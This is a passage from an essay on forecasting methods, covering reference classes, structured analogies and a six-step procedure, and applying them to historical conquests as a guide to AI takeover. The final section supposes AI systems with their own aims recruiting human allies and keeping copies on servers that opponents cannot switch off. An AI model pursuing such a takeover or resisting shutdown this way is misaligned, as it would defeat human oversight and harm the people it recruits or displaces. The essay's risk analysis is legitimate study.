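The average gain over unaided judgement was 14 percentage points, which was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04 on a one-tailed test). Without the dam dispute and a pay demand by professional athletes, it falls to about 5 points. In the nurses' dispute, unaided experts did better.

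The comparison between experts who listed one case and those who listed more is also hard to interpret. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to methods at random, and someone who can name three similar disputes may understand disputes better. But general experience doesn't seem to explain the difference, because people with at least five years as conflict specialists did slightly worse than the rest.

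Experts also made 22 predictions that conflicted with the past cases they had just listed. Those predictions were right 25% of the time, while predicting the same outcome as the closest case would have been right 45% of the time. A forecaster should therefore decide how to turn past cases into a forecast before finding out what those cases imply.

Using real cases also seems to matter. In a companion study, *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green and Armstrong (2004) collected 169 forecasts of the same eight conflicts from novices, who did almost as well as the unaided experts. According to the summary quoted in *Elusive Conflict Experts*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, they also told novices to assume there were 100 similar situations and to base their forecasts on how many would end each way, but this did not make the forecasts more accurate. Similarly, someone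 who imagines 100 worlds like ours and guesses how many suffer an AI takeover has expressed an opinion as a frequency without gaining any evidence.

Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, ran two tests on business decisions. In the first, on private-equity investments, a reference class of past cases worked better than a few cases the decision-maker already knew well. In the second, they compared existing methods of forecasting film revenues with their own, similarity-based forecasting, which gives more weight to past cases that more closely resemble the new one.

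More cases did not always help in Green and Armstrong's study. When they pooled all 210 cases their experts listed, accuracy was only 39% to 40%, whether or not they gave similar cases more weight. Adding cases may work better for investments and films, which have many comparable records, whereas an expert's fourth example of a similar dispute may be a poor match. If so, AI takeover is more like the conflicts, and adding many loosely similar cases could make a forecast worse.

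Both studies used forecasts whose outcomes became known, and the past cases were of much the same kind as the new ones. Neither is true of AI takeover. The studies are some evidence for general habits, such as looking beyond the first case that comes to mind, but they can't show that these habits would make a forecast of AI takeover accurate.

### Proposals from the debate about AI

Barnett wants people to rely much less on analogies in arguments about AI risk. He criticises Ajeya Cotra for repeating a comparison between training an AI and raising a chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear off its owner's face as an adult. He asks why she did not choose a golden retriever. The chimpanzee example shows that a well-raised animal could turn on its owner, but Barnett sees no reason to think AI is more like a chimpanzee than a dog.

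Barnett accepts analogies used only to explain an idea. For arguments from past cases, he thinks the rigorous approach is to look for every relevant example, including those that suggest the opposite conclusion, and then work out the base rate.

This rule would prevent people from citing only the conquests that succeeded, but it doesn't solve the reference class problem, because someone still has to decide which examples are relevant. Bartha's idea of critical features can help with that decision. Chimpanzees and golden retrievers can both have kind owners, but people have bred dogs for tameness over thousands of years. The comparison therefore depends on whether training an AI is more like breeding an animal or raising one.

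David Manheim replies that Barnett's alternative also depends on analogy. Barnett expects AI systems to fit into society much as people do, and calls this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. Manheim objects that Barnett gives no detailed model for this, so it is "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". An explicit analogy at least lets readers see what the argument is. Barnett had said that his picture of the future was not meant as an argument, but Manheim is right about extrapolation in general. Someone who extends a trend also assumes that the future will resemble the past, and should explain why that trend will continue.

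Chris Leong, also replying to Barnett, thinks people need analogies to persuade anyone who finds abstract arguments hard to follow. He suggests pairing each analogy with a plausible rival, then explaining why one fits better or where AI falls between them. He thinks Cotra's interview did this well because it also discussed the idea that AI is a tool like Google Maps. Barnett answered that few well-informed optimists think about AI that way. The best rival is therefore one that an informed opponent would choose, because any analogy looks good next to a weak rival.

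In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) complains that people often don't say what method they are using. He had heard them apply the term "outside view" to reference classes, but also to extending a trend, deferring to experts, and dismissing an idea because it sounds weird. He guesses that only 20% of uses involve a reference class. Reference classes have a good record in forecasting, and he worries that the shared name leads people to trust the other methods more than they should. He therefore asks people to drop the term and name the method.

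Kokotajlo describes an analogy as a reference class "with lower standards", because it can rest on fewer cases and weaker similarities. By that definition, his own argument from Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso is an analogy. He also proposed banning the term "outside view". One reviewer replied that this went too far, since people misuse many useful words, and that asking what someone means by the term would be enough. Kokotajlo called this milder proposal very sensible but stood by his own. Under either proposal, a reader would find out whether a claim about the outside view has data behind it.

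### A six-step procedure

These ideas can be combined into a short procedure for anyone who wants to argue about AI takeover from a past event:

1. State the question and the conditioning event. "How often do coups succeed?" has no clear answer until we know whether a plot that police discovered counts as an attempt.
2. Name the causal mechanism. Say what produced the outcome in the past cases, and which features it depended on.
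3. List the cases, including the failures. In a story that Green and Armstrong retell, members of a team designing a school curriculum in Israel expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman then asked an experienced member about similar teams. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. Their own project took eight.
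4. List the differences that affect the mechanism. For each one, say what we could observe if the supposed difference did not exist.
5. Work through at least one rival comparison. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, it relied on a comparison with Milford Haven, a British port, and looked no further. Critics noted that Milford Haven had not operated for long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.
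6. Say what would change the choice of comparison. Name something that, if it happened, would make the rival the better guide.

Only some of these steps have empirical support:

| Step | Evidence that it improves forecasts |
|---|---|
| 1. Question and conditioning event | No direct test, but rates with different conditioning events measure different things |
| 2. Mechanism | No direct test; the support comes from Hesse's and Bartha's arguments |
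| 3. Cases, including failures | Some: experts who listed at least two cases did better, and a reference class beat a few familiar investments. Green and Armstrong did not test the effect of adding failures |
| 4. Differences | Indirect: listing differences was part of structured analogies, but Green and Armstrong did not test it separately |
| 5. Rival comparison | Indirect: listing at least two cases went with better forecasts, but the cases did not have to be rivals |
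| 6. What would change the choice | No direct test |

Someone who wants a particular answer could still choose a convenient mechanism in step 2 and find cases to match. The procedure makes this easier to notice, because other people can see the mechanism and propose another.

### The procedure applied to small conquerors

Kokotajlo concluded from the Spanish and Portuguese conquests that a small force with a modest advantage can take over a much larger society. One case is enough to show that this can happen, but a forecaster needs to know what share of such forces succeeded when they tried.

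The main candidates for the mechanism are Kokotajlo's growing alliances and Barnett's epidemics. If Barnett is right, the claim should mention a catastrophe.

A list of attempted conquests that includes the failures is harder to produce. Historians could start with the licences to conquer that the Spanish crown issued, because these record expeditions before anyone knew how they would end. Pizarro and Montejo both had one. But Cortés had sailed under orders to explore and trade, so he would not be on the list, and adding him because he won would bias it toward successes. His victory still shows that such a conquest is possible, but without a better list we can't say how often one succeeds.

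The next step is to compare what the mechanism needs with what AI systems have. If Kokotajlo is right about the mechanism, it has at least three critical features:

- People must be willing to join the conqueror. Governments and companies are rivals, and some already use AI to get ahead of each other, so AI systems could find partners. Whether those partners would keep helping an AI that they knew had its own aims is unclear.
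- The conqueror must survive early defeats, as Cortés did by sheltering in Tlaxcala. Copies of an AI would need servers that their opponents could not switch off, which they might or might not find.
- The conqueror's advantage must last until he has enough allies. The AI's opponents would have AI systems too, and could catch up.

We know that divided opponents exist, and we don't know that any of the three features would be missing, so the comparison passes Bartha's test, but it doesn't yet pass Norton's. The best candidate for a fact that covers both cases is that people tend to join the side they expect to win, provided they also expect it to treat them tolerably. If this tendency justifies the inference, evidence from other countries, such as Singh's interviews with officers in Ghana, is as relevant as the history of Tlaxcala. But all of this evidence concerns human leaders, so researchers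 would still have to find out whether people respond to an AI in the same way.

Insurgency is a good comparison to set against conquest because insurgents also start small. Some have won without better weapons than the government's, which supports the claim that a small force can win. But most insurgents in RAND's data fell short of outright victory, and their wars usually lasted much longer than Cortés's campaign. We can't average the two comparisons because the conquests have no usable success rate.

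The choice between conquest and insurgency as the comparison depends largely on whether a modest advantage grows or disappears during the contest. Researchers could study this with war games in which several teams of people negotiate and fight, and one team has a slightly better AI adviser. Conquest would be the better comparison if that team usually ended up leading a coalition of its rivals, and insurgency would be better if the other teams usually united against it or copied its methods.

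After all six steps, the remaining claim is that a force that started small has sometimes taken over a much larger society by winning allies inside it, at least when that society was divided or in crisis. This is a reason to study how AI systems might win human allies, but it doesn't show that a modest advantage would be enough or that an attempt would probably succeed.

A sceptic can fairly reply that many small forces have failed, so a few famous conquests are a poor guide to the odds. The stronger claim, that small forces usually fail and so AI systems would too, has the same problem at step 3, because nobody has a complete list of small forces that tried. At step 4, the sceptic would also have to account for the fact that AI systems, unlike guerrillas, might become much more capable during the conflict.
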